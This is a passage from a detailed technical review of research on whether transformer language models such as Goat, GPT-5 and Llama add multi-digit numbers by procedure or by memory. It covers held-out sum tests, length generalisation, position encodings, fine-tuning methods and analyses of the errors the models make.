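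The withheld sums were chosen in three ways. The first set was random. The second was a square in which both numbers lie between 32 and 95, so its sums are close in value. The third contained the sums whose bits most resemble those of 1010101 + 0101010, although their values are scattered. Every training sum differs from 1010101 + 0101010 in at least six of the 14 bits.

| Withheld sums | Encoder–decoder | nanoGPT |
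|---|---|---|
| Close in written form | 100% | 100% |
| Close in value | 93.7% | 82.0% |

Both models also reached about 100% on the random set. The models therefore didn't need training sums that looked similar, though training sums of similar value helped. Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that the models convert the bits into an internal value, calculate with it, and convert the result back into bits. They compare the middle step to regression (fitting a smooth function to data), which tends to be less accurate in regions without data.

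The binary test avoids a problem with the decimal one, because all eight combinations of two bits and an incoming carry still occur in every relevant column when the square is missing. A model that had learned column addition should therefore have got 100%, so the loss of 6 or 18 points suggests that the numbers' values played some part. Even so, both models got most of the square right although it covered a quarter of the table, whereas Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 failed in the middle of a square that covered less than 5%.

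Two further experiments support the view that the models were calculating. When Maltoni and Ferrara replaced the answers with random bits, which a model can only memorise, the encoder–decoder needed 1,000 passes to learn 87.8% of its training set, compared with fewer than 50 to learn addition. They also found that a linear formula could estimate the sum from the activity in a middle layer, with a typical error of 0.28. Removing this information cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 0.13%, while removing the same amount of other information did not lower it.

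The simplest form of this explanation can't apply to Goat. An internal value with an error of 0.28 is usually enough to identify a whole number below 256. To identify a 17-digit answer the same way, a model would have to store a single quantity to about one part in 10¹⁷, far beyond the precision of the numbers inside LLaMA. The model would have to split the answer into parts, and would again need a way to pass carries between them.

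### What counts as close for 16-digit numbers

The experiments with squares depend on the idea that a neighbouring sum is useful. This holds in a table of numbers up to 99, where the answer to 41 + 57 is only one away from the answer to 42 + 57. But for 16-digit numbers, copying the answer to the nearest training sum gets only the leading digits right.

Correcting the remaining digits would be no easier than doing the sum. Goat was trained on roughly 1,000 sums of this size, and the nearest one typically differs from a new sum by about 2% in each operand, or roughly 100 trillion. To use the old answer, the model would have to find the exact difference between the old and new operands and add it to that answer, which is another long addition.

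Goat couldn't have relied on similarly written sums either. Hu and colleagues treated two sums as similar if they differed in only one digit, and found that GPT-3.5 benefited much more from similar worked examples in its prompt than from random ones. A sum of two 16-digit numbers has 286 similar sums, but the chance that any of them was in Goat's training data is about 3 in 10²⁷.

That leaves similar fragments of sums, and a suitable test for those would withhold a combination of digits in a certain column, instead of a range of numbers. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* describes a small version of such a test, in which the researchers trained small transformers on sums of up to three digits and removed every number with a 5 in one position. The table gives their accuracy on sums with a 5 in that position, compared with models whose training included such numbers:

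| Position without a 5 | Normal order, all digits | Normal order, no 5 | Reversed, all digits | Reversed, no 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 87.5% | 76.7% | 99.9% | 66.0% |
| Tens | 88.7% | 78.5% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Hundreds | 91.8% | 83.5% | 100% | 85.5% |

Removing 5 from the hundreds takes out every number from 500 to 599, so the missing numbers can be 50 away from the nearest one in training. Removing it from the units leaves close neighbours for every missing number, such as 44 and 46 for 45. The gap in the units did more harm in both formats, which suggests that these models depended on digits. If they had depended on closeness in value, the gap in the hundreds should have done far more harm. They could also transfer much of what they knew from one position to another, since they got at least 66% right everywhere.

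Goat's training data contain a similar, accidental gap. Only sums of two 16-digit numbers use the sixteenth column for both operands, and the logarithmic scale makes high leading digits rare. Each pair of leading digits from 6 to 9 should have appeared in that column only about two to four times. Such pairs make up a fifth of the 16-digit test sums if Liu and Low drew the test numbers evenly, and about 5% if they used the logarithmic scale again. In either case, Goat would have scored below its 97.6% accuracy if it had failed on all of them. It probably applied digit facts learned in shorter sums to the sixteenth column. The Llama-2 model trained from random weights could not do this with 4 + 4.

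## Tests on numbers longer than any in training

Goat's training data contain few examples with a sixteenth column and none with a seventeenth. A person adding on paper treats the seventeenth column like all the others. If Goat has learned the school method or another full procedure, one more digit should hardly affect its accuracy.

### Goat beyond 16 digits

Liu and Low tested Goat on longer additions, starting with two 17-digit numbers. They report that accuracy drops gradually as the numbers get longer, and they describe the model's ability to extrapolate beyond the range of its training as limited. They suggest that the same method might work for longer numbers if the training data included them, but at a higher cost.

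A model that had learned the full procedure but made occasional errors would also lose accuracy on longer numbers, but only slowly. If Goat's 2.4% error rate on pairs of 16-digit numbers came from independent errors in each column, the model would get about 97.5% of 17-digit sums right, 97% of 20-digit sums and 95% of 32-digit sums. That decline is too small to be called limited extrapolation, so something else must go wrong after 16 digits.

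Goat's accuracy also falls gradually. About 60% of random sums of two 17-digit numbers have 18-digit answers, and no addition in Goat's training had an answer of more than 17 digits. If the model had been unable to write an eighteenth digit, its accuracy would have dropped from 97.6% to 40% or less, which doesn't fit the reported gradual decline. Goat seems to have transferred some of its skill to lengths it had never practised, which neither lookup nor a separate set of digit rules for each length would allow.

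### Why length is a special difficulty

A transformer takes in all the tokens of a question at once, so it needs a separate signal for their order, called a position encoding. The simplest kind, absolute encoding, adds one vector to the first token, another to the second, and so on. If a small model is trained only on short sums, training never adjusts the vectors for later positions, so they are still random when the model is given a longer sum. Relative encodings instead use the distance between two tokens. LLaMA uses a relative encoding called rotary encoding, or RoPE.

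Relative encodings don't remove the difficulty, because the distance between matching digits also depends on the length of the numbers. For example, in 12 + 34 = 46, with one token for each digit and sign, the model writes the first digit of the answer right after the equals sign. The matching 3 is two tokens before the equals sign, and the matching 1 is five tokens before it. In general, if the second operand has n digits and the answer has L digits, the matching digits are L and L + n + 1 tokens before the last token written. In Goat's training, these distances never exceeded 17 and 34. For two 17-digit numbers with an 18-digit answer, the distances are 18 and 36.

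Such distances were common in LLaMA's pretraining text, so Goat had already been trained on them, unlike a small model trained from scratch. But its fine-tuning included no examples that required matching digits across them.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, traced failures on longer inputs to positions outside the trained range, and found that relative encodings have the same problem. To fix this, they numbered the tokens of short training inputs with a random, increasing selection of positions from a much longer range, so that the model also trained on high position numbers. This raised accuracy on unseen lengths by 12% on average over 15 algorithmic tasks.

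*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) shows how much the position encoding matters. Its small transformers learned to add numbers of up to five digits, and all of them got 100% at those lengths. With absolute encodings, the best models got only 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none of the longer ones. With relative encodings, the best got 99.9% right at ten digits, 98.3% at 15 and 21.3% at 20. Someone who had tested only the absolute version could easily have concluded that transformers memorise short sums. Goat's gradual decline looks more like that of the relative version, as one would expect from its rotary encoding.

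However, these scores mostly measure how well a model handles longer numbers, not long carry chains, because random sums rarely contain such chains. A model could handle numbers three times as long as those in its training and still fail when a carry has to pass through more than a few columns.

### Three ways of fine-tuning on short numbers

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, on sums of one to five digits and tested them on longer ones. They compared three kinds of target:

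- **Direct answer:** the model writes only the sum.
- **Scratchpad:** the model adds column by column from the right, writing down the digits it adds, the carry, and what remains of the two numbers.
- **Rule-following:** the prompt contains a short Python program for column addition. The model recites each line of the program before carrying it out, and writes the values of the variables before and after.

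Rule-following takes far more text than a direct answer or a scratchpad. Hu and colleagues allowed Llama-2-7B 64 tokens for a direct answer, 512 for a scratchpad and 4,096 for rule-following. They trained Llama-2-7B on at least 150,000 examples (their figures vary, up to 500,000) and GPT-3.5 on 100. They tested Llama-2-7B on numbers of up to nine digits and GPT-3.5 on numbers of up to 15.

| Training target | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
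|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Lowest of the three | Between the other two |
| Scratchpad | Under 40% at 9 digits | Lowest; over 40 points below rule-following at 12 digits |
| Rule-following | 99.6% at 6 digits, 99.4% at 7, 96.2% at 8, 91.1% at 9 | Over 95% at 12 digits |

An appendix gives Llama-2-7B's accuracy at nine digits as 90.1% instead of 91.1%. The much larger Llama-2-70B reached almost the same accuracy after training on 20,000 examples, with 89.8% at nine digits.

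Rule-following probably helps in part because it makes digits easier to align. The program stores each number as a list and always removes the last item, so the model never has to count columns. Most of the remaining errors occur in this removal step. For example, the model sometimes removes two digits instead of one, and does so more often as the numbers get longer.

The scratchpad gives less help with finding the right digit. When asked for 496943 + 2382, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B began by adding 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 2, starting one digit too far to the left in the first number. In another example it found the right digits but carried a 1 after adding 0 and 2.

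The method of Hu and colleagues seems to help more by breaking the work into small, labelled steps than by giving the model a rule to read. They describe it as teaching the model to follow explicit rules, but when they removed the program from the prompt, accuracy changed little and sometimes improved. It fell most when the model no longer recited the relevant line at each step.

A model that gets over 95% of 12-digit sums right after 100 short examples can't be relying on similar sums from its fine-tuning. It is carrying out a procedure, but it writes out the steps, and its training data spelled out the algorithm. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether Goat has found a procedure of its own for direct answers.

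#### Why direct answers beat the scratchpad for GPT-3.5

Written steps helped Llama-2-7B add long numbers, but GPT-3.5 did worse with the scratchpad than with no steps. Hu and colleagues think this is because GPT-3.5 could already add. Even when asked for the answer alone, it got 46.2% of 15-digit sums right. A direct answer starts with the highest digit and the scratchpad starts with the lowest, so scratchpad training has to replace the model's existing way of adding, while training on direct answers can leave it mostly unchanged.

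If that explanation is right, the scratchpad should catch up with more training. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of scratchpad examples from 100 to 5,000, the scratchpad overtook direct answers trained on 100 examples but still did worse than rule-following trained on 100. The comparison would have been more informative if direct answers had also had 5,000 examples. A separate experiment without fine-tuning also suggests that the explanation is right. When the prompt contained five worked examples of decimal addition, GPT-3.5 did better with direct answers than with rule-following.

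GPT-3.5's fine-tuning data stopped at five-digit numbers, but its pretraining text presumably included longer ones. A good score on direct answers at ten digits may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about ten-digit numbers, rather than an extension of what it learned from 100 short sums. The same doubt applies to any recent pretrained model. This is less of a problem for Goat's test, because 17-digit additions must be very rare in ordinary text.

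### What made small models extrapolate

Researchers who train small transformers from random weights have removed obstacles one at a time. Most write the answer in reverse, so the model does not have to look ahead for carries.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained a network of 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. With every position encoding they used, the network did better on longer sums when the digits were reversed than when they were in the normal order. Accuracy improved gradually during training with the normal order but jumped suddenly with the reversed order. The researchers interpret this jump as the moment when the network finds the right algorithm.

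Reversal doesn't help the model find matching digits. When Zhou and colleagues trained models on up to ten digits and tested them on 11, a common error was to pick digits next to the ones that should have been added. They therefore put index hints, letters that mark the columns, before the digits. With hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 (shown here without reversal). To find the digits for column b, the model only has to look for the letter b. Without hints, none of the position encodings extrapolated well, and two did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which were in the training range for that test.

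Zhou and colleagues combined reversed numbers and index hints with randomised positions and a relative encoding called FIRE, which uses a small network to learn how much attention to give to tokens at each distance. Their best model added 100-digit numbers with over 98% accuracy. With numbers in the normal order, the model using FIRE still extrapolated to some extent, but its accuracy declined beyond 60 digits. They suspect that the network can no longer handle the carries at that length. The normal-order result is more relevant to Goat, although Zhou and colleagues' model still had index hints.

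#### Position labels tied to the digit's place

Hints make the text longer, and the model has to write the letters as well as the digits. In May 2024, two groups instead put the same information into the position encoding.

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) write all the numbers in reverse and label each digit by its place within its own number, so all units digits get the same label, all tens digits get the next one, and so on. If the labels always started at 1, training on 20-digit numbers would leave label 21 untrained. During training, the labels therefore start at a random point between 1 and 100, the same for every number in a batch, so the model trains on labels up to about 120. In the test, the labels start at 1.

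An ordinary transformer with these labels was trained for a day on one graphics card, with operands of up to 20 digits. It averaged 92.9% accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. McLeish and colleagues then changed the model to feed the question into every layer and run a block of layers more than once, which raised the average to 99.1%. The results support their suspicion that aligning the digits was a bigger obstacle than adding them.

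Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, use a similar scheme that extends the shared labels to the answer and pads the shorter number with zeros. For 653 + 49, the model reads 653 + 049 and writes 2070, which is 0702 in reverse. If the random starting label is 6, both hundreds digits get label 6, both tens digits 7 and both units digits 8. The answer's digits get 8, 7, 6 and 5, so every column has a single label.

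| | Longest numbers in training | Result on longer numbers | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 40 digits | Over 98% at 100 digits | Best of 10 |
| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | 99.1% on average up to 100 digits | Mean of 3 |
| Cho and colleagues | 30 digits | Over 95% up to 200 digits | Median of 8 |

Cho and colleagues also proved that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can use these labels to add numbers up to a length that grows exponentially with the size of the network's internal vectors. No one-layer transformer can add correctly in all cases without any position information. The attention patterns in a trained network closely resembled those in the proof, which is some evidence that ordinary training produced the same algorithm.

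The order of the digits still mattered. When Cho and colleagues left all the numbers in the normal order, their one-layer models became slightly less accurate even at the trained lengths. Six-layer models were more accurate with the normal order, but with the reversed, padded format they extrapolated a little worse than the shallower ones. Cho and colleagues suspect that a deeper network has more capacity to learn shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths. If they are right, LLaMA's 32 layers could be a disadvantage on longer numbers.

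#### Success depends on the random seed

Zhou and colleagues also trained ten copies of their best design, changing only the random starting weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss and perfect accuracy on sums of up to 40 digits. On longer numbers, some were close to perfect and others failed badly. Changing the order of the training data had a similar effect, although a few sets of starting weights gave good results with every order. Stronger regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) reduced the variation only slightly.

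This is the most important result here for interpreting Goat. Two networks with the same design, data and perfect score at the trained lengths can have learned different things, and you can't tell from that score which of them will extrapolate. Liu and Low therefore couldn't have predicted what would happen at 17 digits from Goat's 97.6% at 16D+16D. One model's extrapolation curve also can't show what the same fine-tuning would produce with another seed.

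The range of lengths in training also matters. Zhou and colleagues' models extrapolated to 100 digits when trained on up to 40, to 45 when trained on up to 30, and to 25 when trained on up to 20, but those trained on up to ten didn't extrapolate at all. The effect was milder for Cho and colleagues, whose models reached 70 digits when trained on up to ten and 135 when trained on up to 20. Goat's 16 digits would be a short range by Zhou and colleagues' standard, even with all their aids. A bigger network didn't make up for a short range, since a model of 268 million parameters did no better overall than one of 25 million.

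### Which of these changes go beyond fine-tuning alone

Reversed numbers, zero-padding and index hints require changes only to the training text, so anyone could use them in supervised fine-tuning, but they do change the task. A model that writes 702 as 2070 isn't giving the answer in ordinary notation, and one that writes index letters produces extra tokens that help it keep its place. The new position labels, FIRE and the repeated layers change the network itself.

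All three groups trained their networks on arithmetic from random weights, so their results show what a transformer can learn but not what fine-tuning would do to LLaMA. McLeish and colleagues showed that their labels also work alongside rotary encoding, but didn't test any language tasks.

Adding such aids to an existing model seems to be much harder. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on a range of tasks with numbers. Plain fine-tuning considerably improved results on many of the tasks. Adding special position encodings, number formats or tokenisers during fine-tuning gave no further gain in any setting they tried, and often made the results worse. They think the changes disrupt what the model has already learned. So someone who starts with LLaMA and can only fine-tune it can't use the techniques that helped small models most, at least not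 in any simple form.

### Later results on pretrained models

Pretrained models that answer directly still have trouble with longer numbers. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, on additions in four length bands. Its accuracy fell from almost 100% in the shortest band to around 80%, 40% and 15% in the longer ones. The Qwen2.5 models that Rivadeneira Quintero fine-tuned in 2026 had the same difficulty.

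In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier comparison of training targets to Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned on 12 tasks involving numbers and short programs, using 5,000 examples per task with lengths from one to five, and tested up to length 30. With the smaller model, direct answers, scratchpads and the original rule-following all lost a lot of accuracy on longer inputs. The order of the three varied from task to task, and direct answers sometimes beat rule-following, so the advantage of rule-following in the 2024 addition experiments does not hold for every task.

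Training the models to follow rules on 76 other tasks before the target task helped much more. With this first stage, the 32-billion-parameter model lost very little accuracy up to length 30. Many of the errors that the stage reduced were counting errors, in which the model stopped a loop too early or failed to stop. However, the first stage included inputs of up to length 15, so the model had already practised long procedures on other tasks.

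#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) first trained a small GPT-2 network from random weights to add numbers of up to N digits with a scratchpad. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

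Before this second stage, most mistakes on longer numbers came at the few steps in the scratchpad that dealt with the extra digit, where the model tended to continue as if the number were shorter. A wrong token there always led to a wrong final answer. Reinforcement learning normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, and at these steps the penalty hindered learning. Vassoyan and colleagues weakened the penalty wherever the original model was uncertain. A model trained on up to seven digits then learned eight-digit addition considerably better than with the standard penalty.

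Networks that started with longer numbers did better at first but then stopped improving. Their remaining mistakes were mostly copying errors, which may take much longer to correct.

The model practises on the longer numbers during the second stage, so this doesn't test extrapolation as Goat's test did. It shows that the model can learn to add longer numbers from its own correct answers, not that it already had a procedure for adding them. When the model answers directly, reinforcement learning also gives it less information than supervised training, which supplies the correct digit at every position of a 17-digit sum. A reward for the final answer gives one signal for the whole number, and no useful signal if every attempt is wrong. A short program can generate as many correct sums as needed, so supervised training on longer numbers seems the simpler way to extend a model like Goat. Reinforcement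 learning is more useful when the model writes out steps and nobody knows which steps would suit it best.

### What failure on longer numbers rules out

Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that models which depend on similar training sums naturally can't handle longer numbers, while rule-based reasoning extends to any length. The first half of this is reasonable, but a model can also fail on longer numbers without depending on similar sums. The low-precision adder that Feng and colleagues constructed adds every pair of numbers correctly up to its maximum length but no further. An adding circuit with 16 columns has the same limit, and it doesn't work by memorising answers.

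Goat's decline after 16 digits therefore rules out a full procedure, if that means one that gives the right sum for all operands the model can read. Goat could still have a partial procedure that computes correctly within the trained positions. One objection is that its method of adding may be general, but that it can't properly read a 17-digit number because it loses track of where the digits are. The experiments with small models partly support this objection, since better position labels alone enabled networks that had failed soon after the trained length to add 100-digit numbers. But those networks wrote their answers in reverse. Goat also has to work out distant carries before it writes the first digit, and better alignment alone wouldn't give it that ability.

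Goat's format can help separate the two problems. The model repeats the question before it gives the sum, and copying a 17-digit number requires it to keep its place but not to add. If Goat miscopies the operands, the failure begins before any addition. If it copies them correctly, a researcher can compare its wrong answers with the sums produced by shifting one operand by a column, the error that Zhou and colleagues found in their small models. Mistakes that match neither pattern and occur mainly to the left of long runs of 9s would suggest that the model fails at carrying. Liu and Low released the model, so anyone could run this test.

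## Tests with changed symbols and swapped operands, and the errors models make

Adding longer numbers takes more work, but writing the digits with different symbols or swapping the two numbers does not. Someone who knows column addition should therefore cope with both changes. Yan and colleagues tested models on these changes and measured how accuracy varied with number length. They concluded that current models add by matching familiar patterns and have not learned the rules.

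Their dataset has 100,000 sums of numbers with up to 20 digits and includes every sum in both orders. They expect a model that has grasped addition to meet three requirements:

- **Symbols:** its accuracy stays the same when other symbols replace the digits one for one.
- **Order:** if it gets A + B right, it also gets B + A right.
- **Length:** its accuracy never rises as the numbers get longer.

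Yan and colleagues asked the model to think step by step on ordinary sums, so the scores aren't for direct answers like Goat's. The scores are still relevant to Goat because the researchers also measured how SFT changes them.

### New symbols for the digits

In one of the ten codes, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9. The sum 1996 + 126 becomes dcce + dae, and the answer, 2122, becomes adaa. The prompt lists all 55 sums of two symbols, explains column addition and gives two worked examples. Accuracy collapsed all the same:

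| Model | Ordinary digits | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.07% | 5.97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.88% | 14.21% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 83.65% | 2.62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.00% | 0.58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.58% | 2.51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.34% | 1.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.34% | 0.57% |

The paper's abstract says that 12 models scored 7.5% or less on symbols, but three of the ten models in this table scored higher. In the appendix, Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode did much better, getting 99.16% of the ordinary sums and 55.99% of the symbol sums right.

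As with Hu and colleagues' base-9 letters, a low score may come from trouble with the code rather than with addition. This is more likely if the tokeniser merges several letters into one token, because each digit column then no longer has its own token.

The two prompts also differ in more than their symbols, as the one for ordinary sums contains no rules or examples. When Yan and colleagues added rules and examples to ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B's score for correct carrying, as judged by another language model, fell from 74.49% to between 38.28% and 55.08%. The longer prompt may therefore account for part of the drop with changed symbols, but not for a drop to below 1%.

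Since the symbol prompt supplies both the addition facts and the method, it mainly tests whether a model can follow long instructions. A model that had memorised every ordinary sum could still pass by following the prompt. Failure does show that the model's skill is tied to familiar digits, but it doesn't show that the model memorised its answers, because a pocket calculator follows a procedure and is also limited to familiar digits.

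Other results suggest that the unfamiliar symbols themselves cause much of the difficulty. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tested arithmetic with digits from other writing systems, and accuracy improved most when the prompt included the familiar equivalent of each digit. Models trained to reason at length also tend to do better with symbols. Llama 3.3 70B got 4.01% of Yan and colleagues' symbol sums right, while a version trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek's R1 got 27.19%. That version was less accurate on ordinary sums, however, with 74.19% right compared with 79.63% for the original. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained less from its thinking mode, which raised its symbol score only from 9.25% to 10.81%.

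De Leeuw et al. treat the translation as a task of its own. Their prompts give a dictionary that maps digits to invented symbols, and the model has to translate the question back into digits before adding. The numbers have only three to five digits, which models normally add easily, so a wrong answer most likely comes from the translation.

Yan and colleagues also tried a code in which familiar digits stand for other digits. Qwen2.5-7B got only 1.30% of the shortest sums right, compared with 55.43% when the symbols were letters. (Another table in the paper gives 29.11% for letters.) They see this as more evidence that the model relies on familiar tokens. The same result would also be expected if the model had learned a procedure for adding digits and couldn't stop applying it to their usual values. In that case, many of its wrong answers should be correct sums of the digits as written, which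 would be easy to check.

### What fine-tuning changed

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums and, separately, on symbol sums. Besides SFT, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a right answer over a wrong one to the same question. They class DPO as reinforcement learning, although the model generates no new answers during training.

| Training | Ordinary digits | New symbols |
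|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 0.58% |
| SFT on numbers | 97.17% | 0.00% |
| DPO on numbers | 95.32% | 0.37% |
| SFT and DPO on numbers | 96.95% | 0.28% |
| SFT on symbols | 0.00% | 30.66% |
| DPO on symbols | 50.73% | 24.10% |
| SFT and DPO on symbols | 12.32% | 2.85% |

They conclude that SFT mainly reinforces pattern matching, because the improvement on numbers didn't carry over to symbols. But the original model could hardly do the symbol sums, and training on numbers doesn't teach a model to read a code. A model that had learned a perfect procedure for digits could therefore also score 0.00%. A more informative test would be to teach the original and number-trained models the same code, using short sums, and see which learns long symbol sums faster.

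The table gives little support to their claim that reinforcement learning transfers better to symbols. After DPO on numbers, the model scored 0.37% on symbols, which is above SFT's 0.00% but below the 0.58% it started with. DPO's clearest advantage was on ordinary sums after training on symbols, where the model still got 50.73% right, compared with none after SFT. The model had started at 83.00%, so this advantage reflects less forgetting rather than transfer. It may be due to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights and was 20 times higher for SFT, rather than to DPO itself.

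DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 6.88% of the symbol sums right, which supports the claim somewhat better. Yan and colleagues list the model under reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek trained it by supervised fine-tuning on text generated by the larger R1 model. If anything, its score suggests that SFT on written reasoning helps with symbol sums.

The results by length say more about what SFT on sums can teach:

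| Digits or symbols in each number | Numbers, before training | Numbers, after SFT on numbers | Symbols, after SFT on symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 99.33% | 99.48% | 96.85% |
| 4–6 | 91.92% | 99.39% | 69.41% |
| 7–9 | 83.15% | 97.78% | 23.13% |
| 10–12 | 78.98% | 96.55% | 1.21% |
| 13–16 | 71.25% | 96.71% | 0.00% |
| 18–20 | 56.41% | 86.78% | 0.00% |

SFT on numbers helped most on the longest sums, and its result for 13 to 16 digits is close to Goat's. The same kind of training on symbols taught the model short sums but not long ones. Part of the difference may come from the symbol data, which had to cover ten codes, but SFT on numbers also started from a model that could already add.

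The 97.17% may also include some recall. The dataset contains each sum in both orders, so if Yan and colleagues split it at random, about 80% of the test sums also appear in the training data with their operands swapped. Recall is unlikely to explain much, since the model went through the data only once and had started at 83.00%, but putting both orders of each sum in the same split would have removed the doubt.

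### Swapped operands

Yan and colleagues count a violation of commutativity when a model adds A and B correctly in one order but not in the other. They asked for each sum ten times and report separate counts for violations that appeared in at least five attempts and in all ten. With the most likely token always chosen, three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters violated commutativity in at least five attempts for 15% to 27% of 50,000 pairs.

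That sounds like strong evidence against a procedure, but any model that makes mistakes will sometimes get one order right and the other wrong. Suppose a model gets a share p of its sums right and its errors in the two orders are unrelated. The chance that A + B is right and B + A is wrong is then p(1 − p). This comes very close to the violations that Yan and colleagues counted:

| Model | Accuracy (p) | Expected from unrelated errors | Observed violations |
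|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 22% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 14% | 15% |

This calculation is rough, because accuracy varies with length and Yan and colleagues measured it in a different setting. If their counts include violations in both directions, the expected figures double, so the models violated the rule less often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. In either case, the counts mostly reflect low accuracy.

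Differences between the two orders would be stronger evidence of memorising if they persisted across repeated attempts. When the models chose their tokens with some randomness, Llama 3 8B got one order right and the other wrong in all ten attempts for only one of the 50,000 pairs, compared with six for Llama 3.1 8B and 151 for Qwen2.5-7B. Even these cases don't imply memorising, since the first number's digits are further back in the text than the second's, and a network may find one set less reliably.

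Passing the test wouldn't prove much either. The one-column carry rule gives the same answer for both orders because it uses only the sum of the two digits in each column. A lookup table that contains every sum in both orders would also give matching answers.

### Accuracy by length

Many of the models also failed the length test. Yan and colleagues report that accuracy falls for numbers of four to six digits, rises again for eight to ten, and then declines, which they take as a sign that the models use separate tricks for different lengths. The clearest set of figures in the paper, for Qwen2.5-7B, shows very little of this pattern. Accuracy falls from 98.95% at three digits to 79.18% at nine, stays within half a point of that up to 13 digits, and then falls again. The only sizeable rise is from 51.50% at 19 digits to 57.73% at 20.

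Uneven accuracy across lengths shows that something other than the number of columns affects the result, but it need not be the method of adding. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) points out that changing the length tests both whether a model can represent longer numerals and whether it can apply the procedure to them. If the tokeniser makes some lengths harder to read, accuracy can vary while the method of adding stays the same.

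By the length test, GPT-5 would fail to grasp addition, seemingly because of how its tokeniser splits numbers. Bie and colleagues at Google found that it was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser splits a 30-digit number into ten three-digit tokens, while a 31-digit number ends with a single-digit token. GPT-5 made more mistakes when such a short token was present.

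### Shifted numbers and near-miss carries

Bie and colleagues asked seven models or model versions, most of them from 2025, for 100 sums at every length from one to 100 digits. The prompt told the models to write just the answer, although some of them can reason before they reply. All the models became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns.

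**Misalignment** means adding the right digits in the wrong columns. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. A model that places the second number one column too far to the left adds 1234560 and gets 1790115. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if its first six digits matched those of the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this check about once in 50,000 tries.

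**A near-miss carry**, or close carry error, happens when a column adds up to 9 but the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry. The column total includes any carry from the right. The error gives an answer in the thirties for 10 + 19 = 29, and one in the twenties for 11 + 19 = 30. About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10.

Misaligned numbers and near-miss carries account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's errors were mostly near-miss carries, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which split numbers into three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use single-digit tokens, usually shifted it by one. In both cases the typical shift is one token long, which suggests that the models miscount tokens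 rather than digits.

Both types of error suggest that these models, at least, follow a faulty procedure rather than look up answers. A model that gives the exact total of the two numbers with one of them shifted must have added the right digits in the wrong places. Recalling the answer to some other sum would be unlikely to produce that total.

#### Do the carries fail independently?

If near-miss carries are independent, as Bie and colleagues suggest, with the same probability p of an error in every column that adds up to 9 or 10, one can also predict where the first error will fall. The probability that exactly i of these columns succeed before the first failure is

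p(1 − p)ⁱ

If p is 2% and there are 15 of these columns, the chance that the first error comes at the first of them is 2%, and the chance that it comes at the last is 1.5%.

To test this, they took sums with exactly 15 such columns, which typically have about 75 digits. They set p to match each model's overall error rate, then compared the predicted and actual distributions of the first error's position. The two were often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last of the 15 columns.

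A constant risk of error per carry suggests that a model repeats the same imperfect operation along the number, but that operation may not be the full procedure. A model that used the one-column rule would also make independent errors, so a noisy full procedure and a partial one can produce the same pattern. Bie and colleagues don't sort the errors by how far each carry had to travel, which is necessary to tell the two apart.

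#### Newer models

These figures may already be out of date. In June 2026, *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check on a personal website, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 five attempts at each of seven multiplications, the longest of two nine-digit numbers. Each model got 35 out of 35. The check didn't test addition, but models that multiply this well can probably also add better than the 2025 models. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a wider range of number tasks. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of the errors the strongest models of late 2026 make on 100-digit sums.

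None of the models in these studies was trained for addition alone. Their errors show how general models fail, and a model like Goat could fail in other ways.

### How far ahead models look for a carry

Baeumel and colleagues sorted sums by where the carry comes from. They gave five sets of 100 sums of three-digit numbers to three models that write one digit per token. The one-column rule should always give the correct first digit in the first three sets, but only a guess in the last two, where the tens digits sum to 9.

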